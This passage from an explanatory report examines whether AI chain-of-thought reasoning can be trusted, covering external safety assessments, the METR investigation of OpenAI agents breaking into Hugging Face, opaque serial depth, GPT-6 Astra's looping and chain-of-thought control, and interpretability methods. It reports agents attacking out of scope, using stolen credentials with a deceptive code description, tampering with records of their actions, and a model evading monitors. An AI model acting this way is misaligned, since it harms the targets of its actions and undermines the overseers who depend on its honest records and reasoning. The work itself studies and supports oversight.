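Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the only one of the four whose task explicitly includes analysing internals. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. The other three report more directly to the public, but their terms focus on models' behaviour, transcripts and training records. Of these, Apollo comes closest to testing faithfulness, because one of the claims it will test is that the reasoning behind any subversion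 would be detectable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project with six people. Their access to checkpoints might let them study activations, if OpenAI allows them to do more than sample text.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how either restriction limits its conclusions.

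Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, faces tighter limits in one respect. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. OpenAI also sees the report before release and can request redactions, but the complete version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Publication can be slower than the assessors would like because OpenAI's principles include time to fix problems first, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.

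OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Transluce says its six-week pilot is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, which would show whether anyone requested activations.

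### What investigators could not test after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research employee then spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists their two main sources of evidence as about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had set up without permission.

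About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls HPIM. METR could not query it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that most or all of the remaining agents ran on.

The transcripts were enough to reconstruct much of what happened, but they were weaker evidence about why. METR counted 533 agents as active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. From the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that they recognised the attack as out of scope but thought it would help the board's research into cheating, and that they were generally inclined to help their peers. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training may also have influenced them, because the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The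 agents may therefore have treated requests on the board as instructions.

With access to HPIM, the investigators could have replayed an agent's transcript up to the point where it joined in, with the request reworded or removed, to see whether it still took part. That test requires no interpretability. Activations might also have shown whether the model represented the request as an order, regardless of the reason its chain of thought gave. METR left open a similar question about why agents worked hard to tamper with records of their actions but seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. METR suggests several explanations, including OpenAI's practice of trying not to train on chains of thought, but could not decide between them from the evidence it had.

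Henry searched METR's 91 pages for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. He also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team as saying that most existing techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and agents in complex environments. Even with access to HPIM, experts might therefore not have gotten a clear answer from its internals, but the simpler replay would still have been worth doing.

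Even the written evidence depended on what OpenAI chose to provide. METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from an OpenAI search for signs of intrusion. A later set of 1,196 included transcripts from agents that had used the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything. METR significantly expanded and revised its report because of the new data.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Anyone who uses a model to compare thousands of summaries with full chains of thought could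 have the same problem, so people should check a random sample themselves.

METR's private report to OpenAI included over 100 verbatim excerpts from chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. The paraphrases are clearly marked, but readers cannot check whether they preserve the original meaning.

### Letting others check a confidential finding

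Scientists normally check each other's work by looking at the evidence and repeating the experiment. When the evidence is confidential, a reviewer who sees the full version can at least judge what the public is missing. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR judged that disclosing the five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Readers have to take this judgment on trust, but it gives them a second opinion besides Anthropic's.

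It would be better still if a second team could repeat the tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. To repeat a comparison of stated and internal reasoning, that team would need the same checkpoint, the exact tokens, the analysis code and a record of every intervention, including those that failed. The developer would also have to keep the model available. If OpenAI has kept its encrypted copy of HPIM, someone could still replay the July transcripts. However, most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and some replays might not be exact.

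Technical methods could reduce the need for trust. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that both evaluators and developers have secrets, and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect them. An evaluator might not want a developer to see the test questions, for example, because the developer could train the model to pass them. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them, so that a second team could confirm it was testing the same model. Secure hardware could run the evaluator's code on the developer's weights without showing either side the other's material. These methods can prove that a particular computation took place, but not that the experts interpreted it correctly, since they might have mistaken some other quantity for the model's hypotenuse.

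Independence is harder to secure than confidentiality. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR and Transluce don't accept payment from OpenAI for their assessments, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. But evaluators also depend on companies for future access. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected its judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

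Permanent access would ease that pressure, because evaluators would not need a new invitation after every unwelcome report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear procedures for escalating concerns. But a developer can decline to renew these arrangements as long as they remain voluntary.

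## What the architecture shows about unwritten reasoning

An expert can work out from a description of a model's layers alone how long a chain of reasoning the model could complete without writing anything down. In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and, through attention, across to later positions, but never back down. A result that reaches the top layer can return to the bottom only as a written token, which becomes input to the next pass.

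A model with 80 layers can perform at most 80 sequential steps, one per layer, between one written token and the next, however long the prompt is. Over a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens, it can perform up to 80,000 sequential steps (1,000 × 80), but the result has to pass through a written token at least once every 80 steps. Researchers call the maximum number of sequential steps between written tokens the model's opaque serial depth.

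### From layers to single operations

Counting layers works for similar models, but in unusual designs it isn't clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a smaller unit. They treat the model as a circuit whose parts each combine at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes three steps in such a circuit, because it can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The depth of the network is

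depth = minimum over circuits C of (longest path through C)

where C is any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. For opaque serial depth, a path ends whenever it reaches something people can read, such as a token.

Nobody can search every possible circuit, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper bounds from circuits they can write down. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 steps at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, so a model 27 times larger has a bound only 2.6 times higher.

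Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for an ordinary transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream's vectors, S is the number of tokens the model is reading, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 80 layers, vectors of length 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the depth is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. The two teams allow different basic operations, so this figure isn't comparable with the figures for Gemma. By the second team's count, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

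### Why hard problems push reasoning into text

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks, meaning tasks with many steps that each depend on the one before. If a task needs more of these steps than the model's depth allows, the model has to write out some of its intermediate results. Complexity theorists widely believe, but haven't proved, that some problems require so many sequential steps that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve them, even though a computer can in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain.

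However, a problem that looks sequential may have a parallel shortcut. Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 cards, each naming another card, and the model must say where a player who starts at the first card will be after 1,024 moves. Following one card per layer would take 1,024 layers. But a model could process all the cards at once. In the first round it would compute where every card leads after two moves, in the second after four, and in the third after eight. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 moves, and even at several layers per round they fit into 80 layers. The depth bound therefore doesn't rule out this method, though a model might not learn it.

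A model that saw the same puzzle during training may recall the answer without working it out. Training can also teach a model to do in a single pass what it used to write out in several steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that this doesn't change the model's depth, because the model has the same layers and only uses them better. A correct answer with little written working therefore doesn't prove that the model has an unusual architecture.

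### What the bound can settle about one answer

Architecture alone can rule out some explanations. Suppose an 80-layer model answers a question immediately, and later explains that it tested 10,000 possibilities one after another, using each result to choose the next. The model can perform only about 6,880 basic operations in sequence before it answers, so the explanation can't be literally true, even if the answer is right.

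The bound doesn't help in the triangle case, because an 80-layer model has more than enough depth either to calculate the total or to copy it from the prompt. The calculation only involves squaring two sides, taking a root and adding three numbers. Copying requires even less depth, and attention gives the model a direct route from the planted line to the position where it writes 32. The bound doesn't help with most of the omissions researchers have caught so far either, because following a hint takes almost no serial work.

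When a task needs more steps than fit into one pass, the expert can conclude that some intermediate results went through the text, but a reader may not recognise them. Sheffield and colleagues count tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text or similar material, even if later training garbles the chain of thought. They chose this rule so that a developer can calculate a model's depth before training it. A model with low depth has to write something down during long serial work, but what it writes may still be illegible or misleading.

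### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth, also called looping, lets a model take more steps of computation before it writes each token. In the 80-layer model, for example, layers 31 to 50 could form the loop. The text's vectors pass through layers 1 to 30 as usual, then through layers 31 to 50. The output of layer 50 then goes back into layer 31 instead of on to layer 51. The weights are the same on each pass, but the vectors have changed, so the looped layers can build on their earlier result. After four passes through the loop, the vectors continue through layers 51 to 80 and the model produces a token.

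The longest unwritten stretch is now 30 + (4 × 20) + 30 = 140 layer-steps, so a chain of thought of 1,000 tokens allows up to 140,000 steps. The model stores weights for only 80 layers but does the arithmetic of 140. Some designs fix the number of passes through the repeated layers, while others let it vary with the input.

A looped model still writes one token at a time and can produce a chain of thought. Other designs remove the limit more thoroughly, as the table shows for models with 80 layers and 1,000 positions. The table's figures follow from analyses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Sheffield and colleagues.

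| Design | Longest unwritten stretch, in steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 80 |
| Transformer that runs 20 of its layers four times | 140 |
| Recurrent network, which hands a hidden state from each position to the next | 1,080 |
| Latent chain of thought, where the model feeds its final vector back in instead of a token | 80,000 |

In the last design, the whole chain of thought consists of vectors, so an expert comparator would have no text to compare with the internal reasoning until the model gave its answer. The looped model in the table is much closer to an ordinary transformer, but its developer could keep adding trips through the same block, and fifty trips would bring the figure to 1,060.

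### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Kahn (2026) wrote in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* that the company had used recurrent depth in part of the model, which the news site The Information had first reported. Astra still writes chains of thought, and OpenAI has published excerpts from them, so Kahn's description of the final answer as a looped model's only output in natural language doesn't apply to Astra.

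OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. The looped model above would be within that range if GPT-4 had 80 layers. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so we can't tell from this comparison how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models.

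OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about its behaviour than Sol's do. OpenAI had a second model read each chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer, and then checked these judgments against the known truth. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of chain of thought. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and often left out or weakened the relevant evidence, and some of its chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

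Two sets of tests were exceptions. One, which closely resembles the hint experiments, used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chains of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers acknowledged more often than Sol's that they had used it. An expert who read only the chain of thought could therefore report an omission that the final answer had corrected, so a comparator needs to check both.

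OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers pushed it to. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could conceal reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, which suggests the risk lies mainly in tasks that need little written reasoning. These tests mostly measured what Astra can do when told to hide something, so they are weaker evidence about what it does unprompted.

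### Control over the chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why reading chains of thought works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models struggle to keep information out of the text even when told to. The second reason is about controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request.

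The baseline comes from OpenAI's March 2026 *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid a certain keyword or add a given word to every sentence. Across thirteen models, the share of chains of thought that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The chains of thought often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it. The accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, includes the example of solving a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with instructions like this 5% of the time.

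Larger models had slightly more control in those tests. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer, and after reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards correct results. In one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, controllability fell more than tenfold during this training.

Astra broke the pattern six months later. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking had followed the instruction in only 1.7% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, but Astra managed it in 60.9%. Its control also grew during reinforcement learning instead of shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found 93% compliance for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own evaluation. The March scores cover a wider mix of tasks and lengths, so comparing Astra with Sol and GPT-5.5 better shows how much changed.

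In one of OpenAI's examples, the model has to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. GPT-5.5 discussed the strange instruction in its chain of thought and named a candidate anyway. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, then answered correctly. A model can recall a fact like this in a few steps, so Astra didn't need to write out its reasoning. A long calculation would have been much harder to do while describing a desk, and the UK institute found that Astra's control dropped sharply over longer stretches of reasoning.

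OpenAI acknowledges that CoT-Control tests whether a model obeys a user, which is only a proxy for whether a model with bad aims could disguise its reasoning. The results weaken an argument that an expert comparator might have used a year earlier, that a chain of thought is probably candid because the model couldn't have shaped it. They don't show that Astra rewrites its reasoning when nobody asks it to.

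### Answers without written reasoning

Korbak's first reason depends on how much a model can do before it writes anything, and that amount has changed too. Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing out any reasoning. Some of these tasks required Astra to answer immediately with a number, so it couldn't have moved its working into the answer or a software tool.

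The UK institute measured this ability as a time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to solve problems that the model solves half the time. On competition mathematics without written reasoning, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, more than eight times Sol's 3.6 minutes. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because some of the problems, or similar ones, may have been in its training data, in which case the test would partly measure memory. But other evidence is consistent with this result. In tests by Dhoot, Hao and Roe, Claude Opus 4.8, from a different company, already had little need of written working to multiply large numbers.

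As a model becomes able to do more reasoning without writing it down, its stated reasons for an answer become harder to trust, even if they are sound. If the model can solve a problem without written steps, a correct written solution might describe the method it used or a standard method it did not use. Researchers need evidence from activations to tell which, because the layer count is the same in both cases.

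### The dispute over looping

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote in response to the first reports that, if they were true, OpenAI "seems to be violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network told Kahn that the design was "potentially reckless", and noted that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened in the Hugging Face break-in. Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with detailed technical specifications.

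Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited looping so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Pachocki agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A few days later, Pachocki (2026) gave three reasons in *An Alien Mind*. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which developers have to supervise during training. They are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, have made them much more capable when they don't write out any reasoning.

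Nobody has publicly shown that looping caused the decline. More capable models often need less text for the same problem, so Astra's shorter chains of thought could also have appeared in an ordinary transformer. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear but the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the rise in controllability. It doesn't say the same there about Astra's ability to work without writing, which extra depth would be most likely to affect. OpenAI also found that the two abilities rise together, so looping could have contributed indirectly to the rise in controllability. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in the loop, then compare how much each can do without writing.

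Sheffield and colleagues want developers to calculate and publish the depth of their models. If an architecture is secret, they suggest giving its depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both calculated the same way. This would suit outside experts whose agreements let a developer redact architectural details, since a ratio reveals little about the design. The measure has flaws. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high figure because of long sequences of operations that take very little compute, which the team regards as a fault in its definition of depth. The measure would still be more informative than a comparison with GPT-4, particularly if OpenAI published the ratio between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

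## What attention patterns show and what they leave out

In the triangle transcript, the model's last step begins "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm =", and the model is about to write 32 after the equals sign. Only attention moves information between positions, so anything the model uses at the equals sign from the planted line or from its own working must have arrived through attention, either directly or through other positions.

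### What a head adds

An attention head adds this vector to the residual stream at position i:

output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(vⱼ)

The sum runs over position i and every earlier position. Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the value vector at position j, and f multiplies every value vector by the same matrix. The weight grows exponentially with the score for how well the query at i matches the key at j, so a position whose score is 2 points higher gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight.

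### Looking for the source of the 32

The expert starts with the attention weights from the equals sign to every earlier position. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer has 5,120 sets of these weights for that position. Heavy weight on the 5, 12 and 13 in the model's last step would fit the stated addition, and heavy weight on the planted 32 would fit copying. Any copying would probably involve induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. The planted line also contains "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm =", so an induction head at the second equals sign would attend to the 32 after the first.

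If the heads attend mainly to neither, the model may have recalled the number or received it indirectly. Attention to the planted line can also be ambiguous, because the model could be reading the three sides from it.

Adding up the attention weights for each part of the text can mislead because longer passages collect more weight. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 100-token question and 3,900 tokens of reasoning would give the reasoning 97.5% and a ten-token hint 0.25%. In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found this bias in some early-layer heads of three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Certain middle-layer heads were less affected, and their attention moved through the reasoning step by step as the model wrote its answer.

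In one algebra problem, the correct answer was 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model wrote "C is 0" for the constant term instead of −24. At that point, one of these heads attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had confused the cubic term with the constant. But the attention pattern also fits another explanation. The model had already dropped the −24 in the sentence before that remark, so it could have taken the zero from its own expression, 6r² − 4r, which has no constant term.

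### Why weight is not influence

Suppose a head at the equals sign gives the first token of the prompt a weight of 0.40 and the planted total, 32, a weight of 0.05. The planted total would barely show on a heat map of the weights. But the head multiplies each weight by a vector, and these vectors differ in length (the square root of the sum of their squared entries).

| Position | Weight | Length of value vector, after f | Contribution |
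|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Planted 32 | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

The planted total contributes five times as much with an eighth of the weight.

In real models, too, a token can get a large attention weight but contribute little. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token, whatever it is. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this prevents too much mixing of information from different positions. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that separator marks and punctuation in BERT, an older transformer, got large weights but contributed little. They recommend measuring the length of the weighted vector, αf(v).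 This is better than looking at the weight alone, but it ignores direction. A long vector may point in a direction that later layers don't use, and the outputs of two heads can cancel.

Information can also move to another token position before a head reads it. A head in layer 20 might copy the planted total to the full stop at the end of the line, and a head in layer 50 might then read it from there. The expert would see the later head attending to a punctuation mark. An early layer could also copy the total to the 13 in the model's last step, and a later head attending to that part of the stated working would then be reading the hint.

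Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, try to measure such routes by multiplying the attention weights along them. If the full stop attends to the planted total with weight 0.30, and the equals sign attends to the full stop with weight 0.50, the indirect route scores 0.15, three times the direct weight of 0.05. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solving school mathematics problems, the positions that scored highest were mostly punctuation, line breaks and recurring symbols. The method averages weights over heads and leaves out the value vectors, so it can still overrate positions that contribute little.

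*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) provides an extreme case, in a transformer trained on a number theory problem. The position for the prime 31 had the largest measured effect on the output but received an attention weight below 0.01. The position for 11 was one of the two that received the most attention but wasn't in the top ten for effect.

### The dispute of 2019

Researchers argued over whether attention counts as explanation before anyone was reading chains of thought. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied an older type of model, recurrent networks with a single attention step. For one negative film review, the network's attention weights highlighted the word "waste". They constructed different attention weights that highlighted "was" instead and got practically the same prediction. Across their tasks, attention weights often correlated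 only weakly with other measures of a word's importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a model's output depends on what one means by an explanation, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. They found that misleading attention weights, even where they existed, did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, so the earlier result had not shown attention to be useless. But *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes models trained to give certain words little attention while still relying on them. People found the resulting attention maps more believable. An expert therefore can't assume that attention weights reliably show what a model uses, particularly if its training could have shaped them.

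Later work has made a good case that some heads attend most to the steps that matter. In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) had three other models label the steps in chains of thought as essential or redundant, then measured how much each head attended to those steps while the model wrote its final solution. When an essential step was paired with a redundant one, the best heads in two small R1 distillations gave the essential step more attention in 95% and 96% of pairs, while most heads did no better than chance. The labelling models only read the text, so their labels show which steps look essential. But the researchers also tested the effect of deleting steps. Performance on harder problems fell when they removed the 30% of steps that the best head attended to most, while removing the 30% it attended to least made little difference.

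In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) trained a weighting for each attention head to predict how much removing a piece of text would change the output. Training took about 64,000 passes through the model, but the learned weighting then worked on new examples about as well as methods that need dozens of removals for each example. A plain average over heads was very inaccurate for some models. The method also works with software that doesn't store attention weights, because recomputing them takes less than half the time of one pass.

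### Thought anchors and receiver heads

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared attention with a measure of each sentence's influence that doesn't depend on attention. The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter distillation of R1 and twenty chains of thought, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For every sentence, the model continued the chain 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, the researchers kept only continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They measured a sentence's importance by how much the final answers differed between the two sets.

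Thought anchors are the sentences in a model's reasoning that most influence its answer. In one study, they were more often plans or expressions of doubt than calculations. For example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. In its fourteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply.

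The team then looked for receiver heads, whose attention from later sentences concentrates on a few earlier ones. Heads that did this on one half of the problems tended to do it on the other half too (r = 0.67). Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more effect on later sentences, but the average rank correlation was only 0.22, or about 5% of the variation in ranks. A sentence's position also affects its attention score, because early sentences compete with fewer others for attention.

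Receiver heads seem to matter for performance. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when the team chose receiver heads, and to 37.3% when it chose mostly other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads off, the figures were 48.8% and 52.7%, too close to tell apart. Because the difference became clear only after the team disabled over a quarter of the heads, the experiment provides little evidence about what any one head did in a particular answer.

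JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz tried these methods on legal reasoning in a five-day training project. Models gave verdicts on invented criminal cases, such as one in which a man found with 47 grams of cocaine says it was for his own use. The thought anchors were mostly sentences recalling the facts of the case. The average attention a sentence received correlated only weakly with its causal importance (r = 0.23), and most anchors got less attention than the average sentence because the attention weights favoured recent text. The verdict sentence didn't consistently attend to the anchors either.

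The attention analysis appears to rest on five cases and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the exact correlation means little. The team also averaged over all the words in a sentence, which could hide attention to the few that mattered. It found receiver heads in a larger model but didn't report whether their attention tracked importance any better.

### Blocking a connection

Attention masking tests whether a connection matters by removing it. It sets the score between two positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight exactly zero, and leaves the text unchanged. *Thought Anchors* applied this to whole sentences, hiding each one from all later text. The effects agreed in direction with the resampling results for 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was again low, at 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five sentences apart.

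In the triangle case, hiding the planted line from the equals sign alone cuts only the direct route. *CASE* (2026) includes a proof that blocking an answer's attention to an instruction leaves the route through the chain of thought open. Hiding the line from every later position also closes the indirect routes inside the network. But the steps remain in the text, along with any influence the line had on their wording. Zaman and Srivastava found that a professor's opinion had part of its effect through the wording of the steps.

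Masking attention can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied a model that keeps its intermediate results in vectors instead of words. When the researchers blocked the answer's attention to those vectors and the markers around them, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 3.8%.

Smaller effects are harder to interpret because masking also disturbs the rest of the computation. The remaining weights must add up to one, so blocking a position with a weight of 0.40 raises the others by two thirds (1 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.67). The model also ends up in a state that never occurred in training. When Dong and colleagues masked the 20% of tokens that their method ranked highest, 45.9% of answers changed, compared with 14.9% for the lowest-ranked tokens. But masking a random 20% changed 29.5% of answers, so an expert who blocks a planted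 line should also block harmless lines of the same length and compare the effects.

If masking attention doesn't change the output, that is also weak evidence, because the same information may arrive by other routes. For example, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen3-235B multiplied four-digit numbers more accurately when given meaningless filler text. Preventing the last stretch of filler from attending to any earlier text changed accuracy by no more than 1 to 2 percentage points, and the filler still helped.

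Repeated wording can also make one sentence look like a reason for a later one. In the cocaine case, removing one early sentence of the reasoning strongly affected one that came 16 sentences later, but both contained "The prosecution says" and mentioned the threshold. The model may have been copying a phrase rather than using the earlier sentence as a reason.

### Claims that need a causal test

These limits matter most when an expert has only one answer to examine. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) finds attention from the final answer useful across many examples, but warns that scores for a single example vary with the length and structure of its reasoning.

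| Claim about the triangle transcript | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A head at the equals sign attended to the planted total | Attention weights |
| The head added more from the planted total than from the first token | Weights and value vectors |
| The planted line caused the model to write 32 | Masking with harmless lines for comparison, or another intervention |
| The model added the three sides | A change to the internal value of a side that changes the total as predicted |
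| The model did not use the planted line | Tests that cover the indirect routes as well as the direct one |

Claims that a model ignored something are especially easy to get wrong. For instance, low attention to a search result doesn't show that an AI agent disregarded it, because the model may be getting the information from an earlier position that already attended to the result.

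## Reading what the model represents but does not say

Attention weights show which positions a head read from, but not what information it moved. Just before the model writes 32 in the triangle transcript, the residual stream could hold the correct total of 30, the planted 32, or both, and the same attention pattern would fit all three cases. An expert has to read the activations to tell these cases apart.

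### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation x and returns a probability:

p(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in x, and b is a single number. To train a probe, a researcher collects activations from many runs where the right label is known, adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, then measures accuracy on new runs. For the triangle example, the researcher could run the model on several thousand triangles, planting a total in each prompt and making half of the totals wrong. The probe would use the activation just before the model's own total to predict whether the planted one was wrong. If its predictions were accurate on new triangles, the model would hold information about the error that is missing from its chain of thought.

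The model might still not use that information, since activations contain a lot that later layers don't use, and a probe finds whatever pattern separates its training examples. The probe can also find the wrong pattern. If the false totals in the training set were usually larger than the true ones, it might only be detecting the size of the number. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it could be at another position or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

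### How early the answer can be read

Probes can help show whether a model had settled on an answer before it finished writing its reasons. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used easy questions from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice set covering 57 subjects that mostly tests recall, and hard ones from GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

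At each point in a chain of thought, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. A probe predicted it from the activations up to that point. In forced answering, they cut the text off and made the model answer immediately. A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identified the answer the model had committed to, if any.

*Reasoning Theater*, Goodfire's summary of this study by its researchers, reports that probes reading one position at a time reached at most 31.85% accuracy, where chance is 25%. The researchers then switched to attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position and classify the weighted average of the activations. On the easy questions, the best attention probe predicted the final answer correctly 87.98% of the time, averaged over the whole chain of thought.

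On easy questions, the probe and forced answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, and the monitor caught up later. On hard questions, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The table gives the difference in how fast accuracy rose for the monitor and for the other method. A figure near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as it became readable inside the model.

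| Model and comparison | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

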